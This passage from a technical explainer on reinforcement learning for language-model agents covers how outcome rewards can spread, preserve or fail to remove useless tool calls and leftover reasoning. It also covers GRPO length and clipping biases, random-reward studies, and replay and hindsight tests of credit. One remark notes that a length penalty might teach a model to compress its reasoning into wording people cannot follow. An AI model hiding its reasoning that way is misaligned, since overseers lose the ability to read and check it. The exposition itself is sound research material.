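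Coupling between similar decisions can make a useless action rarer as well as more common. If an agent reads many files in failed attempts at hard tasks, the penalty on those reads may also reduce useless reads elsewhere. Whether the useless action becomes rarer or more common depends on which of the similar decisions are reinforced or penalized most strongly.

One remedy used in training models on mathematics is to weaken the penalty on the parts of wrong answers that most resemble correct ones. Liu and colleagues found that this made their agents slightly worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's mean score on ALFWorld fell from 76.2% to 74.9%. They argue that in mathematics the overlap consists mostly of connecting words such as "so" and "then", whereas in agent tasks it consists of the plans and actions themselves, so weakening the penalty removes much of what the agent should learn from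 failure.

### A habit that spread beyond its prompt

A similar spread occurred in much larger models at OpenAI, although it involved a choice of words instead of a tool call. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, a reward meant to encourage the personality's playful style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

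The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. A shared parameter would produce this pattern if it added the same amount to a word's logit in both settings, because that multiplies small probabilities by about the same factor. A word that goes from 2% to 4% of answers in one setting would go from 0.02% to about 0.04% in the other.

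The habit could also spread because companies fine-tune new models on answers from earlier ones. OpenAI found many mentions of the creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Copying alone could explain that increase, so the comparison during training is better evidence that reinforcement itself spread the habit.

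In the Nerdy setting, the creatures raised the reward directly. In this respect they resemble the file that is worth reading in one setting and useless in the other.

### Whether larger models separate the settings

A small model can learn to tell settings apart if mistakes greatly reduce its reward. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with scrambled names for the numbers. In some problems it had to apply a series of operations to a known number, and in others it had to find the starting number. It could reason forwards from the first operation or backwards from the last. A model that knew only forward reasoning solved nearly all short problems of the first kind but only about 60% to 65% of the second.

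Krishnamurthy and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on both methods, assigned to problems at random, so that it initially chose between them at random. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The model learned to reason forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second, and its accuracy on both rose to at least 95% in all three runs.

They repeated the training with nine problems of the first kind for every one of the second. The share of forward reasoning settled at about 90%, the same as the share of problems where it was the better method. Forward reasoning became much more common overall, but it did not spread to the problems where it worked badly. A single parameter shared across all problems would have pushed forward reasoning towards 100%, because it was the better method for most of them.

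This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement in small models always spreads to cases where the action doesn't help. But using the wrong method greatly reduced the model's success rate, and the two kinds of problem were clearly worded differently. When a useless file read doesn't reduce reward, even a model that perfectly distinguishes useful reads from useless ones earns no more reward by skipping the useless ones.

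Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of two model sizes. With plain GRPO, the success rate on ALFWorld was 43.0 percentage points lower on unfamiliar types of task than on trained ones for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 44.8 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter model. In ScienceWorld, the gap was 19.0 points for the smaller model and 14.2 for the larger. In the same environment, 85.2% of the larger model's judgments of actions matched the labels, compared with 75.2% of the smaller model's. In the first version of the paper, the classifier helped the larger model less, perhaps because it was less affected by coupling or only because it had less room to improve. Both models are small by current standards, so these differences are weak evidence about the largest ones.

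A model's size can also change which habits it ends up with. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models with 150 million parameters mostly converged on TinyGSM's code, while a billion-parameter model trained on the same data converged on solutions in ordinary language. Both sizes lost most of the variety in their outputs, but the larger model would have carried over the habits of a different dataset.

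OpenAI's models, which are far larger than these, clearly behaved differently in the two settings. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Mentions still increased in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward for the personality did not apply and an occasional mention was usually harmless.

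## Chance reinforcement, leftover habits and biases in the update rule

A useless action can become more common even when it shares no parameters with a useful action. It may coincide with high reward by chance in a particular training run, or it may have helped earlier in training and then stopped helping. The update rule may also depart from the exact policy gradient in a way that favours the action.

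### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described the classic case of reinforcement by chance. He kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds still developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, one kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

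Skinner explained this as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that more often, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding. The habits could be very persistent. After Skinner stopped the food, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit faded. When he restarted the feedings, the hopping came back. After it faded a second time, feeding produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the bird never hopped again.

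Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded each bird's behaviour second by second between feedings. In the early sessions, three of the four birds that received food regardless of their behaviour mostly kept their heads in the food opening. This was also their most common behaviour when food arrived, so on Skinner's account the habit should have grown stronger. Instead it disappeared abruptly, and the birds began pecking at the wall around the opening. One bird did not peck in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Pigeons peck when they eat, so the birds had probably begun to behave as if food were about to arrive.

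Soon after eating, when no more food was due, the birds often turned in circles or flapped their wings. These activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement is a poor explanation for them. Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that Skinner had seen some of the same activities and mistaken them for superstitions. This is hard to check because, as Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Skinner's report omits the number of sessions and how closely each habit coincided with food.

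Similarly, a useless habit in a trained AI agent may come from what the model already tended to do, rather than from lucky rewards.

### How far an inert action drifts

GRPO would learn nothing from Skinner's schedule, because it needs both successes and failures in a group.

Even with mixed results, the policy gradient has no feedback loop like the one Skinner described. A more common action coincides with lucky successes more often, but each one raises its logit by less, and the expected change in the logit is still zero.

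The logit of an inert action therefore follows a random walk. Suppose a logit of its own sets the probability $p$ that the agent begins with a directory listing, and each update averages over $N$ attempts. GRPO's advantages have a variance of 1 within any group with mixed results, and the score function has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the standard deviation of the change in the logit is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

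where $\eta$ is the step size. With $p = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.16$ and 64 attempts per update, a typical change is 0.01. Random changes partly cancel, so 400 updates typically move the logit by only 20 times as much as one update, or 0.2. The listing would go from 50% of attempts to about 45% or 55%.

If an action raised the success rate from 45% to 55%, the same training would increase the agent's probability of taking it from 50% to roughly 90%, because the updates would favor the action on average.

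With 256 attempts per update, the typical drift is half as large, and the listing ends up at about 47.5% or 52.5%. This takes four times as many attempts in total. If the developer kept the total the same by making a quarter as many updates with a step size four times as large, the larger batch would not reduce the drift.

Drift has no preferred direction, so if a developer repeated the training with different random numbers, the listing would become more common in about half of the runs and less common in the others. A rise in nearly every run would need another explanation. A developer who can afford to train a large model only once can't make this comparison, and the model keeps whatever habits that run produced. Large drifts are slow to reverse because the changes shrink as a probability approaches 0% or 100%. At 99%, they are a fifth as large as at 50%.

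In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train agents for a skating game between teams of three. Everyone on a team received the same reward when one member passed a checkpoint or scored, so an agent's reward often resulted from a teammate's actions. Iskander and colleagues thought this made the agents prone to superstition, so they increased the batch size. They did not report a comparison with smaller batches, so we don't know how much the larger batches helped.

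Iskander and colleagues also stopped the agents from choosing actions that were impossible at that moment and so would have had no effect. They call this measure imperative for overcoming superstition. Before they introduced it, training was unstable, and training with penalties eventually produced agents that did nothing.

### Habits that outlast their usefulness

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes write reasoning they don't need. One explanation is that this reasoning is vestigial, like an organ that was useful to a species' ancestors but no longer has a function. On this account, training reinforces a pattern of reasoning whenever it correlates with reward, even if it doesn't help the model reach the right answer.

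The main evidence comes from a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. When Arditi made the trained model answer immediately, it mostly gave the same answers, with a small loss of accuracy, so by the end of training it hardly needed the written reasoning.

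But correlation with reward isn't enough to explain why the model kept writing remarks about nationality. Attempts at the same application differ only in the text the model happens to sample, so if a remark goes with correct decisions, either it affects the decision or some earlier text affects both. A remark that affects the decision is useful, but if earlier text affects both, the expected push on the remark is zero, as it was for the scan after a thorough plan.

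Other versions of the experiment suggest that the reasoning did affect decisions at first. Training made the model mention the relevant attribute more often under some hidden rules and less often under others. For example, if the rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income, a model that mentions income will usually argue for the wrong decision and lose the reward, so training makes these mentions rarer. This explanation works only if the mentions influence the decision.

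It is more plausible that the reasoning helped at first and later became redundant. Suppose the model mentions nationality in 20% of its attempts, and decides correctly 65% of the time with the remark and 40% of the time without it. Over the next 250 updates, it learns to apply the rule without writing anything, and its accuracy without the remark rises steadily to 65%. With the step size from the drift example, the remark would come to appear in about two thirds of attempts. From then on, the remark no longer affects accuracy, so the expected update neither reinforces nor removes it. If the model had learned to do without the remark in 125 updates, the remark would have levelled off at about 40% of attempts.

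If the model later decides every case correctly, all the advantages are zero, so chance reinforcement no longer changes the habit. The same could happen with tool calls. A coding agent that often has trouble finding files may benefit from listing directories before each edit, and it may keep doing so after it has learned to find files by name.

Arditi's test used only the fully trained model. Repeating it on versions saved during training would show whether the reasoning had once been useful.

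A length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer text, would probably remove leftover reasoning, because the redundant text would then have a negative causal advantage. A penalty for each tool call could remove leftover calls in the same way. But a length penalty might teach a model to compress its reasoning into wording that people can't follow. It could also remove useful information, since leftover reasoning may reveal what the model considered earlier in training.

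Some doubt that training on outcomes alone often leaves much vestigial reasoning. They suspect that the known examples come from unfamiliar tests or from training that also scored the reasoning. The loan task was simple enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how common vestigial reasoning is in harder tasks.

### Dividing by length

The exact policy gradient adds up the updates from all of an attempt's tokens. The original GRPO formula also divides this sum by the number of tokens in the attempt, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a bias. It reinforces each token more in a short success than in a long one, and penalizes each token less in a long failure than in a short one. This may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. The paper reports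 the same bias in several popular open-source versions of PPO.

Dividing by length can change the expected push on an inert action if the action makes the attempt longer. Suppose an attempt has $L$ tokens without the action and $L + k$ with it. If $\bar A$ is the average advantage of attempts that share the same history, the expected push on the action's logit is

$$p(1-p)\,\bar A\left(\frac{1}{L+k} - \frac{1}{L}\right).$$

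The expression in brackets is negative, so the push has the opposite sign to $\bar A$. At the start of an attempt, $\bar A$ is zero because all attempts in the group have the same history. An inert listing at that point gets no push on average, however long it is. Later in the attempt, training discourages a long inert action if the attempt is going better than average and reinforces it if the attempt is going worse.

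Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 attempts with thorough and quick plans, scanning unrelated files doubles the length of an attempt. The attempts with a scan then have half the weight of the others.

| Plan | Push from attempts with a scan | Push from attempts without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | +1.2 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Quick | −0.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Without the division by length, both totals were zero. With it, training makes the useless scan rarer after thorough plans and more common after quick ones. In the same way, it would encourage an agent that has already gone wrong to continue with a long, pointless search. If the length includes only what the agent writes, a scan's commands and the reasoning around them count, but the list of files it returns does not.

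Some experiments fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two models trained with a related method, and the one that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than the one that learned only from correct responses. But the bias doesn't explain every difference between the effects of training on correct and incorrect responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and found the same trends in performance after correcting for the bias.

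A variant called Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead of each attempt's length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it when responses become longer but not more accurate.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to tasks that the agent almost always solves or almost always fails, though it doesn't bias the update for or against an inert action. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65, while four successes get only +1 each. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with 6,000 tasks, those with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient with the division and 14.3% without it. An action that helps only on the hardest tasks would therefore get a little more reinforcement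 with the division, and some of that could spread to other tasks through shared parameters.

### Clipping and random rewards

Clipping is another possible source of bias. PPO and GRPO often use one batch of attempts for several updates, and clipping limits how far those updates can move each token's probability. With a common threshold of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model produced the token, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it is 20% lower.

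If the reward is a coin flip, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average between the two limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones, so clipping tends to return a token to its original probability. But a token that starts above about 83% can't reach its upper limit, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Any correction it gets from clipping is therefore upward, so a useless habit that is already very common could become more common.

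Random rewards provide a direct test of the theory, which predicts aimless drift when no action affects the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues instead found a large improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. As accuracy rose, the model also reasoned in computer code more often. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

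Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which they say amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. That tendency happened to work well on these problems. If they are right, training reinforced reasoning in code only because the model already favoured it, even though it had no effect on the reward.

A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, whereas random rewards made training unstable and brought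 no reliable gain.

Clipping still has a role in this explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so clipping tends to raise them further. On the new problems, many tokens had probabilities closer to 50%, where they can reach either the upper or the lower limit and the corrections roughly cancel. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the format of the prompt. Before training, the model had scored much better without the standard chat format than with it.

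Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination is the main reason random rewards can improve accuracy. In their experiments, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although its training collapsed at around step 150.

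Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the model matters most, because random rewards do less damage when most of its answers are already correct. This could explain why training is steadier for stronger models, but not why accuracy rises. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards, the advantages of the correct answers, before division by the standard deviation, add up to 12 × 0.25 = 3. By Chen and colleagues' formula, random rewards reduce this sum by 3 on average, to zero, so the update doesn't favour the correct answers on average. This holds for any number of correct answers.

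Their Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since they report signs of it in both of the models used to make the improved one. But contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce such gains, because a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the same problems didn't improve as much.

For side actions, Chen and colleagues' results on variety matter more than the disputed gains in accuracy. Random rewards steadily reduced the variety of Qwen's outputs with clipping and increased it without clipping. Clipping could therefore make common habits more common even if it doesn't cause the accuracy gains, although the researchers did not track particular habits. When they trained the same model on harder competition problems, its accuracy rose and fell like a random walk, as the theory of drift predicts.

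Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies up to September 2026, consider the cause of the gains an open question because the experiments differed in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The broader evidence on scoring errors is also limited, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. They found no study of how such errors affect training agents, so it is unclear whether random or unreliable rewards would change an agent's use of tools in a consistent direction.

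## Measuring whether an action contributed to success

In the examples so far, we assumed that a scan of unrelated files had no effect on the outcome. With a real agent, a developer has to check. The developer can run a replay test, either by deleting the action from a recorded attempt and running the remaining actions again unchanged, or by returning to the point just before the action, replacing it with a different one and letting the agent continue freely. The developer can also show a model the whole attempt, including its outcome, and ask how much the action mattered.

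| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the action and replay the rest | Could the recorded later actions have succeeded without it? |
| Replace the action and let the agent continue | How would the agent's chance of success change if it did something else here? |
| Ask a model that knows the outcome | Does the action look important to someone who knows how the attempt ended? |

An action's causal advantage depends on what the agent would do afterwards, so only the second test approximates it. None of the tests shows whether the user had authorised the action.

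### Deleting an action

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion to label the steps of successful attempts in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Going through the steps in order, the procedure removes a step, together with any later steps that become impossible without it, and reruns the rest. If the task still succeeds, all the removed steps count as redundant. Otherwise the step counts as necessary.

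In one example, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to a drawer, opens it and finds nothing, then goes to a second drawer, opens it and finds a spoon. Then it goes to the countertop, sees a knife, washes it and delivers it. The procedure labels the first four of the ten steps redundant because the recorded trip to the countertop works as well without them.

But the agent did not know where the knife was. Suppose there are only three places to look, the knife is on the countertop, and the agent has time to check two places, which it picks at random. If it opens the first drawer and finds it empty, two places remain, so it picks the countertop next with probability 1/2. If it wastes that turn instead, it has one look left for three places, and the probability is 1/3. Opening the empty drawer therefore raised its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. Deletion does not measure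 this gain because the recorded next action, going to the countertop, already reflects what the agent learned from the drawer.

Wen and colleagues recognise this problem for actions that only gather information, such as examining an object. Deleting such an action never makes a later action impossible or changes the outcome, so they label all of these actions necessary by default. However, they sort actions by verb, and opening a drawer counts as changing the environment, so the default does not cover the drawer search.

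The problem is worse for coding agents, whose side actions are mostly listing directories and reading files. Deletion would label all of these redundant and the exception would label them all necessary, so neither would distinguish useful reads from useless ones.

A step can also look necessary when it isn't. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes the clothes from the cabinet. Removing only the walk back makes the task fail, even though neither walk was needed.

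Deletion takes little compute, because the environment can rerun the recorded actions without the model. It may also be useful for training, even though it doesn't measure causal advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues' method reached a success rate of 95.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.5% for GRPO. Their trained agent averaged 7.9 steps in successful attempts, compared with 11.3 for GRPO's, which suggests that GRPO's agent could have avoided around 30% of its steps. But their method also trains on repaired versions of old attempts, and leaving these out lowered the results more than leaving out the credit for individual steps.

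In *VimRAG*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from the history of an agent that answers questions by searching text, images and video, then re-evaluated the attempt. Successful attempts frequently contained redundant steps. In failed attempts that had found the evidence, removing the redundant steps improved performance, so those steps were harmful, presumably because the irrelevant material distracted the model.

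This test has the same weakness as the one with the drawers. In a case Wang and colleagues describe, the agent's first search reaches a dead end, and the agent then tries a new query. Deleting the first search leaves the second in place, although the agent may have thought of the second only because the first failed.

In a successful attempt, their training method traces which searches the answer depended on and updates only on those. In a failed attempt, it leaves out the searches that found relevant information. In the earlier group of eight attempts, one success raised the probability of the directory listing as much as three failures together lowered it. If the developer leaves the listing out of the update only when the attempt succeeds, only the three failures affect it, and the listing becomes rarer. That is good if the listing is useless, but an exploratory search that helped by ruling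 something out would also become rarer.

### Replacing an action

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{a'} - Y_a \mid s_t\right],$$

where $Y_a$ is the outcome if the agent takes $a$ at this point and $s_t$ is the history so far. They prove that, given the history, the success rate after an action the agent happened to choose equals the success rate after someone made it choose that action. As in on-policy training, only the random draw is left to vary.

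The test requires a record of everything the agent saw. If the agent's software drops or summarises old text, part of what influenced the choice may be missing. The environment must also respond the same way each time, and it always did when He and colleagues repeated each of 100 actions three times.

If the agent makes almost the same choice every time it reaches a point, rerunning it from there provides no other action to compare. In that case, the researchers substitute another action, execute it, and give the agent the tool's actual output before it continues. An invented output would change what the agent sees as well as what it does.

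The most detailed test of this kind is by Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*. It uses 43 recorded ALFWorld attempts by a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and four points from each attempt, which makes 172 points. At every point, the model continued 16 times after the action it had originally taken and 16 times after each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random numbers, for a total of 27,520 continuations. If $p(a)$ is the success rate after an action, the measured effect of the original action $a$ is

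$$p(a) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(a_k),$$

where $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the alternatives.

This formula is close to the causal advantage, which compares an action with the agent's usual mix of choices, but it gives the four alternatives equal weight. If one of them would ruin the attempt but the agent almost never chooses it, the original action looks more valuable than it is.

The two sets of continuations measured the same effects, so their estimates differ only by chance. The Pearson correlation between the estimates, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.330.

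| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the two sets disagree about the order of all the small ones. The figures would fit a case where a few actions matter a great deal and most matter very little. Replays could then find the decisive actions but could not reliably rank the rest.

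The ranking was more stable within a single attempt. Of the 150 untied pairs of points from the same attempt, 103 had the same order in both sets. The overall Spearman correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.134 to 0.517.

### How many replays it takes to call an action inert

Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were distinguishable from zero. The typical interval was 59 percentage points wide, so some of the other 169 actions could have had substantial effects that the test did not detect.

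Smaller tests can be even more misleading. In an earlier measurement with three continuations per action, 105 of the 172 measured effects were exactly zero. With 16 continuations, 31 of those 105 were no longer zero, though none was distinguishable from zero. If an action succeeds 20% of the time and its alternatives never do, all three of its continuations fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so the test would show no difference about half the time.

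We can estimate how many replays a developer would need. If two actions both succeed about half the time and the agent continues $n$ times after each, the 95% interval for the difference extends about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

on either side of the estimate. With $n = 16$, that is 35 percentage points. To narrow it to 5 points takes about 770 continuations of each action, and to narrow it to 1 point takes about 19,000. Fewer are enough when success is very likely or very unlikely. If both actions succeed 90% of the time, about 280 of each give an interval of 5 points either way.

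Replays can show that an effect is smaller than some limit, but no number of them can show that it is exactly zero. Small effects can still matter in training. In the earlier calculation of drift, an action that raised the success rate by ten percentage points went from 50% to roughly 90% of attempts in 400 updates. With sixteen continuations per action, a replay test would usually miss an effect of that size.

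He and colleagues had the same difficulty with a coding agent that had to find the files relevant to a bug. They ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks, which took 12.7 hours. The effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with a feasible amount of computation. The variation in results came mainly from differences between tasks.

A developer who wants to know whether training reinforces a habit can measure the habit's average effect instead of the effect of every single action. Replacing a directory listing once at each of 770 points estimates the average effect of listings about as precisely as 770 replacements at one point would estimate the effect of that one listing. If listings help in some projects and harm in others, the average can be near zero even when most listings have an effect, so the developer would have to measure the two kinds of project separately.

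### Asking a model afterwards

A model can assess every step of an attempt in a single reading, which takes far less compute than running hundreds of continuations. But if the model is given the whole attempt, its input includes consequences of the action it is assessing. For example, a directory listing might make the agent work more carefully, and the careful work might lead to success. The model may then credit the careful work and give the listing no credit, even though the listing caused the careful work.

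He and colleagues predicted that showing judges the later steps would shift their blame towards the end of an attempt. To test for this bias, they varied how much of the attempt a judge could see, and its blame shifted systematically when the later steps became visible. The replays were too imprecise to establish which step was really to blame, but this result doesn't depend on knowing that.

Zhang compared a judge's scores with the measured effects of actions. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, scored each step −1, 0 or 1. The measured effects came from an earlier audit with three continuations per action. Within an attempt, the median Spearman correlation between scores and effects was 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168), which was better than chance but weak. The correlation could also have a simpler explanation than insight into causes, such as a tendency to score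 certain types of action or stages of an attempt higher.

Part of the weakness may come from noise in the measured effects, which would lower even a perfect judge's agreement with them. Zhang also compared the scores with effects measured using 16 continuations per action, but could include only 13 of the 43 attempts because the scores or effects in the others varied too little. The median for these 13 was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775, which is too wide to show whether the judge was useless or quite good. The median for the same 13 attempts was also 0.775 with three continuations per action, so the extra continuations don't explain why it is so much higher than the 0.114 from a different set of 32 attempts.

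### Hindsight credit

Hindsight credit assignment replaces the judge's opinion with a probability. If we know that an attempt succeeded, how likely is it that the agent took this action? Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the idea to language models. With a single reward of 1 for success at the end, the original formula for the expected reward after action $a$ reduces to

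$$Q(s,a) = P(\text{success} \mid s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $h$ is the probability of the action given the history and the success, and $\pi$ is its probability given the history alone. By Bayes' rule, $h/\pi$ equals the success rate with the action divided by the overall success rate at that point. Imitating successful attempts multiplies the action's probability by this same ratio.

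For an inert action, the ratio is 1 and the advantage is zero, provided the history includes any cause that the action shares with success. The earlier agent scans unrelated files after 60% of thorough plans. Of the 40 successes with a thorough plan, 24 include a scan, which is also 60%, so the ratio is 1. If the history leaves out the plan, the comparison is between all 60 successes, of which 28 (47%) include a scan, and all attempts, of which 40% do. The ratio is then 1.17, and the useless scan receives positive credit.

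In practice, Tan and colleagues do not compute this ratio. Their method, called HCAPO, tells the model how the attempt ended and computes the average log-probability that it then gives to the tokens of each action. Exponentiating this average, after scaling it by a temperature setting, gives a score $m_t$ for step $t$. Instead of dividing the score by the ordinary probability of the same action, they divide it by the average score of all $T$ steps in the attempt:

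$$\rho_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} m_k},\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max}\right).$$

The clip function keeps the result between two limits. HCAPO multiplies $\rho_t$ by the attempt's reward, discounted for the number of steps remaining, and compares the product with the group average. It then adds the outcome of this comparison to the usual GRPO advantage.

This substitution can give credit to an action that has no effect, merely because the agent takes it often. Suppose that at some point the agent has an 80% chance of scanning and a 20% chance of going straight to work, and half of its attempts succeed either way. Knowing that an attempt succeeded changes neither probability, so the exact ratio is 1 for both choices. If the average score in the attempt is 0.5 and each action is a single token, HCAPO's ratio (at a temperature of 1) is 1.6 for the scan and 0.4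 for going straight to work. The limits and higher temperatures reduce the difference but don't generally remove it. Training would then favour the scan because the agent already chose it more often, even if the history contained every common cause of scanning and success.

HCAPO also sets negative hindsight terms to zero in successful attempts, so this part of the update never penalises useless steps in them.

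HCAPO nevertheless raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld to 91.4%, from 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, attempts fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with about 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues also report a falling share of redundant actions, but they define an action as redundant when the model's hindsight probability for it is 0.9 or less, so this result can't confirm that the scores identify useless actions. The shorter attempts are better evidence that the agents wasted fewer actions, but the discount alone could have encouraged them by giving early steps more credit in short successes than in long ones.

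Zhang compared an adaptation of HCAPO's scores with the measured effect of each action, using three continuations per action. The median correlation within an attempt was 0.019, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.081, so there was no detectable agreement.

Zhang also tested whether the scores could be used to identify where a failed attempt went wrong. For each of 30 failures, Zhang returned to the lowest-scoring of the four points and took the alternative that had succeeded most often in the first set of continuations. In the second set, this alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action at the same point. But it did only 3.3 points better than the same procedure starting from a randomly chosen point, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from trying several alternatives rather than from using the score.

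Zhang also trained a smaller model for six updates with HCAPO-style scores, once with the hindsight information and once without it. The model trained with it solved 70 of 128 tasks, and the one trained without it solved 72. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the first model's training contained different rewards, so there was little to learn from, and the test can't rule out a benefit from the hindsight information.

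### Skill and luck

An attempt's result can also be divided among its steps by following the expected chance of success. Let $V(s_t)$ be that chance before the agent acts, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ the chance once it has chosen an action but has not yet seen what the action returns. If $R$ is the final reward, then

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_t \underbrace{\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big]}_{\text{skill}} + \sum_t \underbrace{\big[V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{luck}}.$$

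After the last step, $V$ equals the reward. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sums account for the whole difference between the reward and the initial expectation. He and colleagues prove a version of this for coding agents, with one part for the agent's choice and another for the tool's output.

The skill term is the causal advantage, so it is zero for an inert action, but the luck term may be nonzero. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of projects that use a familiar framework and 20% of those that use an unfamiliar one, and the two are equally common. Listing the directory reveals which kind of project the agent has but doesn't affect whether it succeeds. The agent's expected chance of success goes from 50% to either 80% or 20%, so the luck term is +0.3 or −0.3. A method that credited the listing with the whole change would reward it in familiar projects and penalise it in unfamiliar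 ones. These rewards and penalties cancel on average, but they add noise that using the skill term alone would avoid.

A developer has to estimate $V$ and $Q$, and the estimates can reintroduce the problem of common causes. If the model that estimates them receives the agent's thorough plan as input, it should predict an 80% chance of success both before and after the decision to scan unrelated files, so the scan gets an estimated skill of zero. Without the plan, the model will predict 60% before the decision and 70% after it, because scans are more common after thorough plans. The scan then gets an estimated skill of +0.10, although it contributed nothing.

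## Whether outcome reward increases needless tool calls

The number of tool calls tripled during training on outcome reward in one experiment, but stayed about the same or fell in others. A rise alone doesn't show that training reinforces useless actions, because the extra calls may help. The table lists four explanations for the calls a trained agent makes, with a test for each.

| Explanation | Test |
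|---|---|
| The calls help on the training tasks | Block them in the trained agent and see whether its success rate falls |
| Useful calls spread to tasks where they are useless | Train with and without the tasks where calls help, and count calls on the others |
| Chance, or a bias in the update | Repeat the training with new random numbers, and with a corrected update |
| The agent already made the calls, and nothing removes them | Count calls just before and after reinforcement learning |

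None of the studies ran all four tests, but most ran something close to one of them.

### More calls on hard problems

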